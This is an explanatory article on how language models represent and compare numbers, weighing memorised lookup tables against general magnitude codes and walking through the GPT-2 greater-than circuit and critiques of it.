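# Memorised lookup tables and generalised number representations as explanations of mathematics in language models

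## How a language model handles numbers, and the question about its arithmetic

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the network's weights, which number from millions to many billions, until those probabilities fit a very large collection of writing. Models trained this way add, subtract and compare numbers with varying success, using methods that their developers did not design.

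Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for those means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In a well-known study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. A war cannot end before it starts, so a sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32, and GPT-2 small puts most of its probability there. The model could be using stored facts about which years follow which, or an internal code for magnitude, in which 45 counts as more than 32 whether the numbers are years, prices or pages.

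### Cutting numbers into tokens

A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2), and the model receives a list of token numbers rather than characters. GPT-2's tokeniser uses byte-pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts*, this procedure starts from single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full, so frequent strings end up as single tokens. It treats numbers like any other text, and which numbers get their own token looks arbitrary. In GPT-3's vocabulary, for example, 710 may have one while 711 does not.

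GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732, a fairly rare string, into 17 and 32, but keeps 1700 and the years of the twentieth century as single tokens. Because GPT-2 never receives 17 followed by 00 in ordinary text, Hanna and colleagues left every single-token year out of their test.

Most later tokenisers cut digits by a fixed rule:

| Models | Rule for digits | 1732 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none; frequency decides | 17, 32 |
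| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | groups of up to three, from the left | 173, 2 |
| PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen | single digits | 1, 7, 3, 2 |

Developers have not settled on one rule for splitting numbers into tokens. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) covers two recent open models, Qwen3 and Olmo3. Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits, while Olmo3 mainly splits them into groups of three. Llama 3 would split the 1745 in the example sentence into 174 and 5. A prompt that ends at 17 therefore breaks the number where there would normally be no token boundary, so the GPT-2 test would need changes to work on Llama 3.

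Tokenisation also affects what a model could memorise. If a network compared two-digit tokens using a table with one entry per pair, the table would need at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, which is few for a network with more than a hundred million weights. Llama 3 has a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999, so its table would need a million entries, and many of those pairs must be rare in any training text. A table for single digits would need only 100 entries, but it could not compare 1745 with 1732 by itself. The network would also have to find the leftmost place where the digits differ and ignore everything after it, or else first combine the digits into something like a whole number. When numbers are split into digits, a network could also order many pairs by token length alone, which has little to do with magnitude as such. In Qwen and Gemma, 99 takes two tokens and 100 takes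 three, while in Llama 3 each takes one, according to the token counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

How the tokenizer splits a number can have a large effect on accuracy. Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5 add numbers of seven to nine digits. Without commas, the tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 into 352, 945 and 6. It splits their sum, 11831536, into 118, 315 and 36, so the pieces of the answer do not line up with the pieces of the question. Commas make them line up (8, 302, 080). Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% with commas, and other separators such as # worked about as well, which suggests the gain came from the split rather than from the model's familiarity with commas. When the sum had more digits than either number, the model without commas was right only 8.25% of the time, and nearly every wrong answer had three correct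 digits followed by a wrong fourth. Singh and Strouse take this regularity as a sign of some systematic procedure, since fuzzy matching to similar sums seen in training should produce messier errors. That seems fair, though a systematic procedure can still use memorised pieces.

Tokenisation also shapes the internal number codes. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from scratch only on addition. When numbers spanned several three-digit tokens, each token of the answer was a sum that wraps around at 1,000, plus a possible carry, and the trained networks converged on the same regular number code. When each number and each answer fitted in one token, the task did not impose that wrap-around, and the codes varied with the training algorithm and the random starting point. Training on single-token numbers can therefore do much less to push a network towards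 an organised code.

### From tokens to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The example sentence has twelve tokens. For each token, the network looks up an embedding, a learned list of 768 numbers, and adds a vector that marks the token's position in the sentence. The lookup uses only the vocabulary entry for 32, not its digits or value, so any similarity between the embeddings for 32 and 33 has to come from training.

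Each of the twelve positions then carries a running state through the network's twelve layers. Researchers call this state the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that it is simply a sum: each component takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), per layer. At the last position, above the second 17, the final state is therefore

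final state = embedding + outputs of 144 attention heads + outputs of 12 MLPs.

The network is tractable because its prediction depends on a sum of 157 terms, and a researcher can examine what each term contributes.

The embedding at the last position has no information about the start year, because the token there is 17 and the 32 is four positions earlier. Only attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It multiplies the last position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, converts the products into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream. A head whose weights fall mostly on the 32 copies information about 32 to the last position. GPT-2 small has several such heads.

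The MLPs work on one position at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the account of them on which most later work on arithmetic rests. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming state and f is a simple function, for instance one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each i is one neuron. Its key kᵢ is a pattern: the better x matches it, the more strongly the neuron fires. Its value vᵢ is a fixed vector, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its firing. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of the attention heads.)

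Geva and colleagues examined the patterns in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students in language processing to look for common features. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Some were shallow, such as text that ends in the word "substitutes". One neuron in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, as in "between 3 pm and 7", which is similar to the sentence about the war. The neurons' outputs matched their inputs much less closely. In the upper layers, the word a neuron's value favoured most was the word that followed its best example in at most 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Neurons also rarely act alone. A typical input activated hundreds per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed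 from that of every individual neuron in it.

The word "memories" can be misleading because the same formula can describe a lookup table or a more general calculation. A neuron is a table entry if its key matches "the start year is 32" and its value raises the scores of 33, 34, 35 and so on. But a key may also match "the start year is somewhere in the thirties", which makes the neuron a rough rule, or measure how far the state lies along a direction that grows with the year, which makes it a step in a magnitude calculation. We can't tell which of these a model uses just from knowing that its arithmetic runs through MLPs. We also need to know which inputs each neuron fires on and how the outputs combine.

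After the last layer, the network multiplies the final state by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. For the war sentence, the question is whether, among the tokens from 00 to 99, those above 32 together get more probability than the rest. The whole computation from tokens to probabilities is one forward pass.

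### Four basic tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a model's internal states. The probe leaves the model unchanged and only measures how separable the information is at a given layer, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) explained. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and position of Llama3-8B to pick the answer to prompts like "226 – 68 =" from a thousand candidates. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 onwards, so the answer takes readable form there. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because probes can succeed on states that have no causal connection to the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) discusses this problem at length.

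Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information a component carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activity, runs it on a second prompt that differs in one respect, replaces one component's activity with the saved version, and sees how the output changes. For the war sentence, the other prompt can have 1701 in place of 1732. If a component carries the start year, pasting in its activity from the 1701 run should shift probability towards end years like 15, which come after 01 and before 32. The result applies only to the difference between the two prompts. If two components do the same job, disrupting one may change the output little, because the other still does it.

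In ablation, which is cruder than patching, the researcher replaces a component's activity with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks what the model then gets wrong. An average over sentences with many different start years contains no particular year, but it also lacks any other information the component held about the original sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching for this reason. They consider the average somewhat better justified than zeros, since zero activity has no special meaning in a network.

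The logit lens translates a model's internal states into words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It multiplies the state from a middle layer by the unembedding, as though that state were the final one, and shows which tokens score highest. On the phrase "model with 175", GPT-2's middle layers favoured "million", and later layers favoured a comma instead. Researchers also apply the method to the output of a single head or neuron to find which years that component raises or lowers. The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, which is often untrue of early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings on the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the change of coordinates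 between layers.

### What is in dispute

Hanna and colleagues note that, in their own result, the attention heads might deliver the start year to MLPs that have merely memorised which numbers come after each start year. Nikankin and colleagues similarly ask whether a model adds and subtracts by applying a general procedure, as a child does with column addition, or has stored the problems from its training text. The difference matters in practice because a code for magnitude should work for numbers and settings that training never paired, while stored answers work only for the cases they cover.

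A model that completes "The Seven Years' War lasted from 1756 to" with 1763 may be repeating a sentence that appeared many times in its training text, but the test sentences name no particular war. Hanna and colleagues generated them from 120 nouns, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and hundreds of start years, so most of them probably appear nowhere in the training text. If GPT-2 memorised anything useful here, it was the order of the years rather than whole sentences.

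Written reasoning is also separate from the question of how a model handles numbers in a single forward pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps makes a new pass for each token and gets its own words back as input, so it does not have to do the whole calculation in one pass. In Singh and Strouse's addition tests, GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy when it first rewrote the numbers with commas. Models can do far less without written steps, although the amount is growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's success rate without them at 50% on tasks that take a person about three minutes. The theorems that frontier models proved in 2026 do not show whether a single pass compares two numbers by table or by magnitude, because a model writes a proof over many passes, each with access to everything written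 so far, and the proof could succeed either way.

Correct answers alone cannot establish whether a model uses a memorised table or a general representation of magnitude within one forward pass. The test has 97 start years, from 02 to 98, and a complete table and a perfect representation of magnitude would produce the same output on all of them.

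## What each hypothesis says and predicts

### The two poles

If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, the question "is y greater than x?" has 100 × 100 = 10,000 cases, which fit on a square grid with a row for each x and a column for each y. A cell holds 1 if y is greater than x and 0 if it isn't. Row 32, for example, has zeros in columns 0 to 32 and ones in columns 33 to 99. Each row has one more zero than the row before it, so the grid looks like a staircase.

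A lookup table stores this grid with a separate parameter T(x, y) for each pair, so training on (32, 45) changes T(32, 45) and none of the other 9,999 parameters. A network with such a table could be trained on (32, 45) a thousand times and still be unable to answer (32, 46).

A number representation consists of a function f that gives each number a code and a single operation that takes two codes and returns the answer. In the simplest version for comparing two numbers, f(x) is one quantity that rises with x, and the answer is the sign of f(y) − f(x). Any increasing function works, including a logarithm, so a network with an unevenly spaced number line still counts as having a number representation. The code may also include information that comparison doesn't need, such as the last digit.

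This definition doesn't specify where f comes from. GPT-2 looks up a learned vector for 32, so for individual numbers f is itself a stored list of a hundred codes. Seven bits are enough to give a number's place among a hundred, so the list needs about 700 bits, compared with 10,000 for the grid. The dispute about GPT-2 is therefore whether it stores the result of comparing each pair, such as 32 and 45, or stores a place for each number and computes the comparison. A model that receives 1, 7, 3 and 2 as separate tokens could instead compute f from the digits, which would also cover numbers absent from its training data.

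### How large a table fits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a transformer can store. They trained GPT-style models, with roughly 80,000 to 7 million parameters, on strings of randomly drawn tokens. One random string gives no help in predicting another, so anything a model predicted better than chance must have come from memory. The amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added little capacity.

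Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card gives 124 million parameters for the smallest GPT-2. If the figure of 3.6 bits carries over to a model of that size, the capacity is about 446 million bits, or 56 megabytes. Each cell of the comparison grid takes one bit:

| Largest number | Cells in the grid | Share of GPT-2 small's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10,000 | 0.002% |
| 999 | 1 million | 0.2% |
| 9,999 | 100 million | 22% |
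| 99,999 | 10 billion | 22 times the capacity |

A full table is therefore possible only for numbers up to about 21,000, which includes all four-digit numbers but not all five-digit ones. Larger models can extend the table only to slightly longer numbers, because each extra digit multiplies the number of entries in the table by a hundred. With 8 billion parameters, the limit is about 170,000.

The estimate of 3.6 bits is open to dispute. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite an earlier figure of 2 bits per parameter for facts in synthetic biographies, which would lower the limit to about 16,000. Their own experiments suggest a higher capacity. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), searched for the best training settings at each size, and found that the width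 a network needs grows only logarithmically with the number of facts. They attribute the lower capacities in earlier work to short training and poorly tuned settings.

Even with that trend, GPT-2 small can't hold a five-digit table. Its weights, at 32 bits each, total just under 4 billion bits whatever the training method, while the table has 10 billion cells, or 5 billion if the network stores only one of each mirrored pair. The training text is also too short to contain every comparison. According to Hugging Face, GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages, and writing out 10 billion five-digit comparisons at 11 characters each would take 110 gigabytes.

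These limits leave enough room for a lookup table of two-digit numbers, so they don't show that the model must have learned a better method. Training still favours compact solutions to some extent. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised examples until they reached capacity, then began to learn reusable patterns instead. GPT-2's training text is hundreds of times larger than its estimated capacity, so even a small table takes up space that the model could use for other parts of the text.

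Comparisons are also easy to compress. Basareh and colleagues found that transformers need less capacity for structured facts than for random ones, for example when one fact follows from two others. Comparisons have this structure, since 32 < 45 and 45 < 60 together imply 32 < 60. The capacity calculation is for 10,000 unrelated answers, but a trained network could use less capacity by storing the answers in a form that uses the relations between them.

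Morris and colleagues also give a formal definition that separates memorisation from generalisation, but it can't tell a table from a number representation. They compare the trained model with a reference model that captures how the data arise, and define

unintended memorisation = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

where X is the data, Θ the reference model, Θ̂ the trained model, and H the uncertainty that remains about the data. If the reference model includes the order of the numbers, it leaves no uncertainty about any comparison. Both terms are then zero, and a complete table of 10,000 stored answers counts as no memorisation at all. That suits a study of what a model retains about particular training examples, but the question here is how the model produces its answer.

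### What happens when a network compresses the table

For a fixed sentence form, the state at the last position of GPT-2 varies mainly with the start year x. Neuron i then has some activity aᵢ(x), and its value vector adds some amount bᵢ(y) to the score of each candidate end year y. Over the whole grid, its contribution is aᵢ(x) · bᵢ(y), a column of 100 numbers multiplied by a row of 100 numbers. Hanna and colleagues point out that no single neuron can compute greater-than in this way, because the start year only scales the neuron's row and never changes its shape. A layer has to build the staircase from a sum:

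S(x, y) = a₁(x)b₁(y) + a₂(x)b₂(y) + a₃(x)b₃(y) + …

How well can a few such products do? The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, breaks a grid into products and ranks them by size. The sum of the first r is the closest that any r products can come to the grid, if we measure closeness by squared error. The mathematics is neatest for "y is at least x", which is the same staircase moved over by one cell. For n numbers, the sizes of the components (the singular values) are

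σₖ = 1 / (2 sin((2k − 1)π / (4n + 2))), for k = 1, 2, …, n.

A short proof appears in *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2022), which uses the same triangular grid to compute running totals. Differences between neighbours undo a running total. Multiplying the inverse of the grid by its own transpose therefore gives a matrix with 2s along the diagonal (apart from one corner) and −1s on either side, which takes differences of differences. Applied to a suitable wave, this matrix changes only the height of the wave, so the components of the grid are waves too. With numbers from 0 to n − 1, component k is proportional to

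cos((2k − 1)π(x + ½) / (2n + 1)) · sin((2k − 1)π(y + 1) / (2n + 1)).

For n = 100, the grid has 5,050 ones, so its squared cells add up to 5,050. The first singular value is about 64.0, and its square, 4,094, is 81% of that total. This share hardly depends on the range, because the square of the largest singular value is roughly 4n²/π² (Kaarnioja, 2020, *Bounds on the spectrum of nonsingular triangular (0,1)-matrices*) and the total is roughly n²/2, which gives the first component a share of about 8/π², or 81%.

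The table below shows what a sum of the first few products assigns to four cells in the row for x = 50.

| Products kept | Share of squared total | y = 40 (should be 0) | y = 49 (should be 0) | y = 50 (should be 1) | y = 60 (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 98% | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

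With ten products, numbers ten apart get nearly the right value, but the step between 49 and 50 shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Near the ends of the range, ripples in the waves are large enough to reverse some close comparisons. For x = 5 and y = 4, the ten products give 0.54, which counts as a yes if the threshold is one half.

The first component has the shape of a quarter of a wave. Its column falls steadily with x and its row rises steadily with y, so it is largest for an early start year and a late end year. A researcher who found a neuron like this would naturally call it a magnitude neuron, but compressing a table into fewer products is enough to produce it. A compressed table therefore looks like a magnitude code, and it loses precision near the diagonal, where the two numbers are close.

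The calculation gives a baseline, although real neurons need not follow these waves and training doesn't minimise squared error on this grid. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons in one GPT-2 layer add up to an imperfect greater-than operation. Any ten products would reproduce the staircase imperfectly, so we can't use that result to decide whether the neurons belong to a table or to something more general.

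Training can produce a lookup table that resembles a magnitude code. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer attention model to report the running maximum of a sequence of numbers between 1 and 1,000. Each number was an arbitrary token with its own trainable vector, so the model could learn about size only from the task. It reached over 99.9% accuracy. One direction accounted for 70% of the variation among the learned vectors, and a number's position along it rose almost steadily with its value. When the input had just two numbers, most errors occurred when the larger number came first and the two were close in value. The vectors work like a magnitude code for pairs, but they are a thousand separately stored entries, with none for 1,001.

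### Two products and a threshold

The staircase can be described exactly with a much shorter formula than any sum of waves. The quantity y − x + ½ is positive when y is at least x and negative otherwise, so its sign gives all 10,000 cells correctly. It takes only two products, (y + ½) · 1 and 1 · (−x). The sum of waves needs all 100 products to match the grid exactly, because it has to reproduce the zeros and ones themselves. The shorter formula doesn't have to, because a threshold at the end converts its value to a yes or no.

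That works directly when the answer is yes or no, but the greater-than task requires scores for a hundred candidate end years at once. If a layer simply added y − x + ½ to the logits, the model would favour 99 after every start year, because adding the same −x to every candidate's logit doesn't change the softmax output. The network has to combine x with something that differs between candidates. The score −(y − x − 5)², for instance, peaks five years after the start. When the square is expanded, only −y² and 2y(x + 5) vary with y, so two products are enough here too.

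A score of this kind gives a smooth hump. If the hump is broad, it has no sharp edge at the start year, but Hanna and colleagues observed a sharp edge in GPT-2's output. A network could produce this edge with many neurons that switch on at different points along the magnitude line, each adjusting the scores of a few end years. Such a network would have a real magnitude code, but if it had a separate switching point for every year, its last step would be hard to tell from a table with one row per start year.

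A magnitude code also has its own difficulty with close numbers. In communication complexity, the branch of theory that studies how much two parties must tell each other to compute something, the sign-rank of a grid is the smallest number of products whose sum has the right sign in every cell. Harms and Zamaraev (2023), in *Randomized Communication and Implicit Representations for Matrices and Graphs of Small Sign-Rank*, give it as 2 for greater-than, at any size. They also define the margin of a code, which is the distance of the closest call from the boundary relative to the lengths of the vectors:

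margin = min |p · h| / (‖p‖ ‖h‖),

where p is the vector for one number and h the vector for the other. An evenly spaced code in two dimensions has a margin of about 0.016 for a hundred numbers and 0.00016 for ten thousand.

Extra dimensions help, but no code can keep a fixed margin as the range grows. The best possible margin matches the discrepancy of the grid up to a constant factor. *The discrepancy of greater-than* (Srinivasan and Yehudayoff, 2023) proves that this discrepancy is π/(2 ln n) apart from smaller terms, and the main term halves between n = 100 and n = 10,000. Since networks compute with limited precision, a magnitude code should also produce more errors on close numbers, particularly over wide ranges. So the distance effect, the rise in errors as two numbers get closer, fits both a compressed table and a noisy magnitude code.

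### Mechanisms in between

The compressed table is intermediate between a memorised lookup table and a generalised number representation. Its pieces are shared by many pairs of numbers, so training on (32, 45) also affects (32, 46), but they cover only the numbers used to build it.

A bag of heuristics is a set of partial rules whose effects on the scores add up. Suppose one neuron fires for start years in the thirties and raises the scores of 40 to 99, another fires above 25 and lowers 00 to 25, and a third fires from 30 to 34 and raises 35 to 39. For the start year 32 all three fire, and together they raise the scores of 35 to 99. They don't change the scores of 33 and 34, so the model will get those two wrong unless another rule covers them. Nikankin and colleagues found such a mechanism in Llama3-8B's arithmetic and class it as neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Each rule is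 again a column times a row, but the shapes are blocks with edges instead of the compressed table's smooth waves. Errors should therefore collect at the edges.

Under the local comparator hypothesis, a model represents the size of each number but compares numbers with separate mechanisms that each cover a limited range. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the two numbers being compared has a position along its own direction, some neurons compare the positions only within limited ranges, and later neurons merge the results. Such a model could correctly represent the size of numbers that no comparator covers, but it would fail to compare them.

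The digit table combines memorised comparisons with a general place-value rule. Its hundred entries record whether the first digit in each possible pair is smaller than, equal to or greater than the second. To compare two numbers of equal length, the network uses the entry for the first place where they differ. For 1732 and 1745, that is the entry for 3 and 4. This works for numbers of any length, as long as the network can line up the digits. GPT-2 would need to be able to read both 3 and 2 from its vector for 32.

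In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a digit-level mechanism for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) summarises their result as two parallel paths, one that adds single digits exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. The first path needs only a ten-by-ten table, while the second needs some representation of magnitude.

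*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar digit-level component in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Across all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, some neurons track the last digit of the sum, (x + y) mod 10. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5, for example, covers 1,000 of these additions, far more than a table entry for one pair would but far fewer than an adding procedure would. Whether such a model memorises or generalises can therefore depend on the level at which it is examined.

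### Telling the mechanisms apart

The most direct test uses pairs that never occurred in training, because a full table is the only mechanism that could not produce even a partial answer for them. This test is hard to run on a pre-trained model such as GPT-2. OpenAI never released its training text, and there are only 10,000 two-digit pairs, so most of them probably appear in it. Researchers can instead train their own model and leave some pairs out of the training data, or use numbers so long that no text could contain every pair. Testing rare numbers is a weaker substitute. A table should fail on rare pairs even when both numbers are common, but if errors depend only on how rare each number is, the model may just represent that number poorly.

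A digit table and a magnitude code of limited precision behave much alike on short numbers but differ on longer ones. If the digits line up, comparing 73,215 with 73,216 is in principle no harder for a digit table than comparing 5 with 6. It is harder for the magnitude code, which has to distinguish two positions that differ by one part in 73,000.

Success with new notations, such as "thirty-two" or XXXII, would not rule out a memorised table. A network might convert them into its usual representation of 32 in an early layer and then get the answer by any method, including a table. Success would show that the notations share a representation, but not how the network then uses it. Reuse across tasks would not rule out a table either, since many kinds of sentence could lead to the same one.

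A model that computes f(y) − f(x) could in principle answer the reverse question easily by flipping the sign, but it must have learned when to do so. GPT-2 small predicts later years even when the sentence asks for an earlier one. This is evidence against a general ability to compare, but only weak evidence about whether the model has a magnitude code. Success on the reverse question would not rule out a table either, because a later component could reverse the stored answers.

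Removing the magnitude code may not settle which hypothesis is correct, for two reasons. First, the largest component of a compressed table is monotonic, so removing everything that rises with the number would damage a compressed table as badly as a true magnitude code. Second, a researcher may remove the wrong direction. In the running-maximum model of Hindupur, Fel and Ba, a linear probe recovered the numbers' values almost perfectly (R² = 0.981), but the probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.216 with the direction that governed comparison. Removing the probe's direction could therefore leave much of the model's ability to compare numbers intact.

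Swapping the order component often changed how the model ordered numbers, but rarely which number it reported. When the researchers replaced only a number's order component with that of a larger number, it kept its place as the maximum for longer at 40% of the relevant positions, and the model reported the larger number at under 1% of them. When they swapped everything except the order component, the model reported the larger number at 92% of positions, and the order changed at under 3%. A number representation predicts this kind of separation, but so does a compressed table with an ordered main component.

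The table below lists what each hypothesis predicts if its mechanism works alone, a new notation doesn't go through a conversion step first, and no later component reverses stored answers.

| Test | Full table | Compressed table | Bag of heuristics or local comparators | Digit table with place-value rule | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs | Chance | Mostly right | Right where the pieces cover the pair | Right | Right |
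| Rare numbers | Wrong where entries are missing | Unreliable | Right inside well-covered ranges | Right if the digits are readable | Right if the number has a good code |
| Close numbers | No harder than others | Errors gather here | Errors gather at the edges of ranges | No harder in principle | Harder if the code is noisy |
| Longer numbers | Chance | Chance | Chance outside the covered ranges | Right while the digits line up | Right if the code extends, except on close pairs |
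| New notations | Chance | Chance | Chance unless rules exist for them | Right if the notation yields digits | Right if the notation yields a magnitude |
| "Smaller than" | Needs new entries | Needs new entries | Needs new rules or comparators | Same table, answer reversed | Same code, sign reversed |
| Reuse across tasks | Only if context switches on the same table | Only if context switches on the same table | Partial | Yes | Yes |
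| Removal of the magnitude code | No effect | Large loss | Partial loss for heuristics, large loss for comparators | Little effect | Falls to chance |

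## Tracing the greater-than circuit in GPT-2

### The task and its two scores

Hanna and colleagues built their main test sentences from one template, "The NOUN lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the start year within it. For each of 10,000 sentences, they drew a noun and a start year between 1000 and 1899. They excluded single-token years, then the lowest and highest remaining year of each century so that every sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer, which left 768 start years.

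They scored the output in two ways:

probability difference = P(end year > YY) − P(end year ≤ YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

GPT-2 small's probability difference averaged 81.7%, so valid years got between 82% and 91% of the probability on average, depending on how much went to tokens other than two-digit numbers. The model's most likely continuation was always valid.

A model that always answered 99 would score 100% on probability difference while ignoring the start year. Cutoff sharpness checks for this by measuring the jump in probability at YY itself. GPT-2's probability starts to drop 15 to 20 years after the start, so a typical valid year gets only around 5%, which makes its cutoff sharpness of 6.0% a large jump. The greater-than task doesn't require the later drop, and Hanna and colleagues suggest that it occurs because GPT-2 learned from its training text roughly how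 long wars and dynasties last.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output everywhere that output goes. For example, MLP 10 adds to the final state directly, but it also feeds the heads and the MLP of layer 11, the last layer (numbering starts at zero). If patching MLP 10 lowers the score, the drop may come from either route.

Path patching changes a component's output along chosen routes only. To test the direct route from MLP 10 to the logits, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on the normal sentence and on a copy whose start year ends in 01. They computed the logits using MLP 10's output from the 01 run and everything else, including the input to layer 11, from the normal run. To test whether a head matters because of what it feeds into MLP 10, they patched both routes from the head through MLP 10, one going straight from there to the logits and the other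 passing through MLP 11 first.

Because the 01 copy supplies a valid but wrong start year, patching a component that matters raises the probability of years that are too early, and the probability difference falls. Anything the two sentences share, such as a general preference for late years, cancels out and can't show up in the circuit.

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 contributed most directly, along with head 1 of layer 9 (head 9.1). They next looked for whatever fed those MLPs, starting with the last one:

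| Component | Main sources | Drop when they patched the direct route | Drop when they patched the routes through later MLPs | Effect on end years, by logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 | 14% | 39% | Marks the start year |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8 and head 9.1 | 28% | 32% | Raises years above the start |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 | 56% | 16% | Raises years above the start |
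| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 | Only has a direct route | None | Raises roughly the next 50 years |

The seven heads in the table attend from the end of the sentence to the start year. They read what the first few layers, mainly MLPs 0 to 3, have computed from that token. The greater-than pattern first appears in MLP 9, so MLPs 9 to 11 seem to perform the comparison in sequence, with MLP 8 preparing their input.

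### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the normal sentence only to the circuit's routes and the 01 copy to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score, and the cutoff was slightly sharper, at 8%. A longer version of the circuit, traced back to the input tokens, scored 71.5%.

The reverse test gave the 01 copy to the circuit and the normal sentence to the rest of the model. The score fell to −36.6%. A model that gave every end year the same probability would score about −2%, so this model strongly preferred years that were too early, as it should if a working circuit receives 01 as the start year. The result shows that the circuit controls the answer. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the model couldn't do the task, because the circuit was pushing the output towards the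 wrong years.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. When they replaced activity with that from a copy of the prompt with the year ending in 01, corrupting the entire model did less harm than corrupting the circuit alone. This did not happen when they replaced the activity with zeros. They concluded that this kind of knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

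Shi and colleagues also put the circuit through three strict tests, and it failed all of them. An ideal circuit should do better than the full model on about half of the sentences and worse on the rest. When the circuit is removed, the score of the remaining model should be unrelated to the full model's score. The circuit should also contain no connection that makes as little difference as a randomly added one. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the circuit's connections without reducing its faithfulness. However, the circuit matched the full model much better than random circuits that kept 90% of the model.

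Part of that excess may come from how researchers wrote the circuit down. Shi and colleagues took their set-up from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which turned Hanna's diagram into an explicit list of connections. The diagram allows so many early inputs to the heads' queries that they would have made up over half of the list, and Conmy and colleagues replaced them with a simpler set. Their version of the circuit scored 72% on 100 sentences, compared with 84% for GPT-2.

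The particular heads are partly interchangeable. The automatic search in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found a different set of heads. With all MLPs left in place, that set scored 0.761, against 0.768 for Hanna's. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that a search based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's states into a small number of active features, also produced a smaller circuit that performs comparably.

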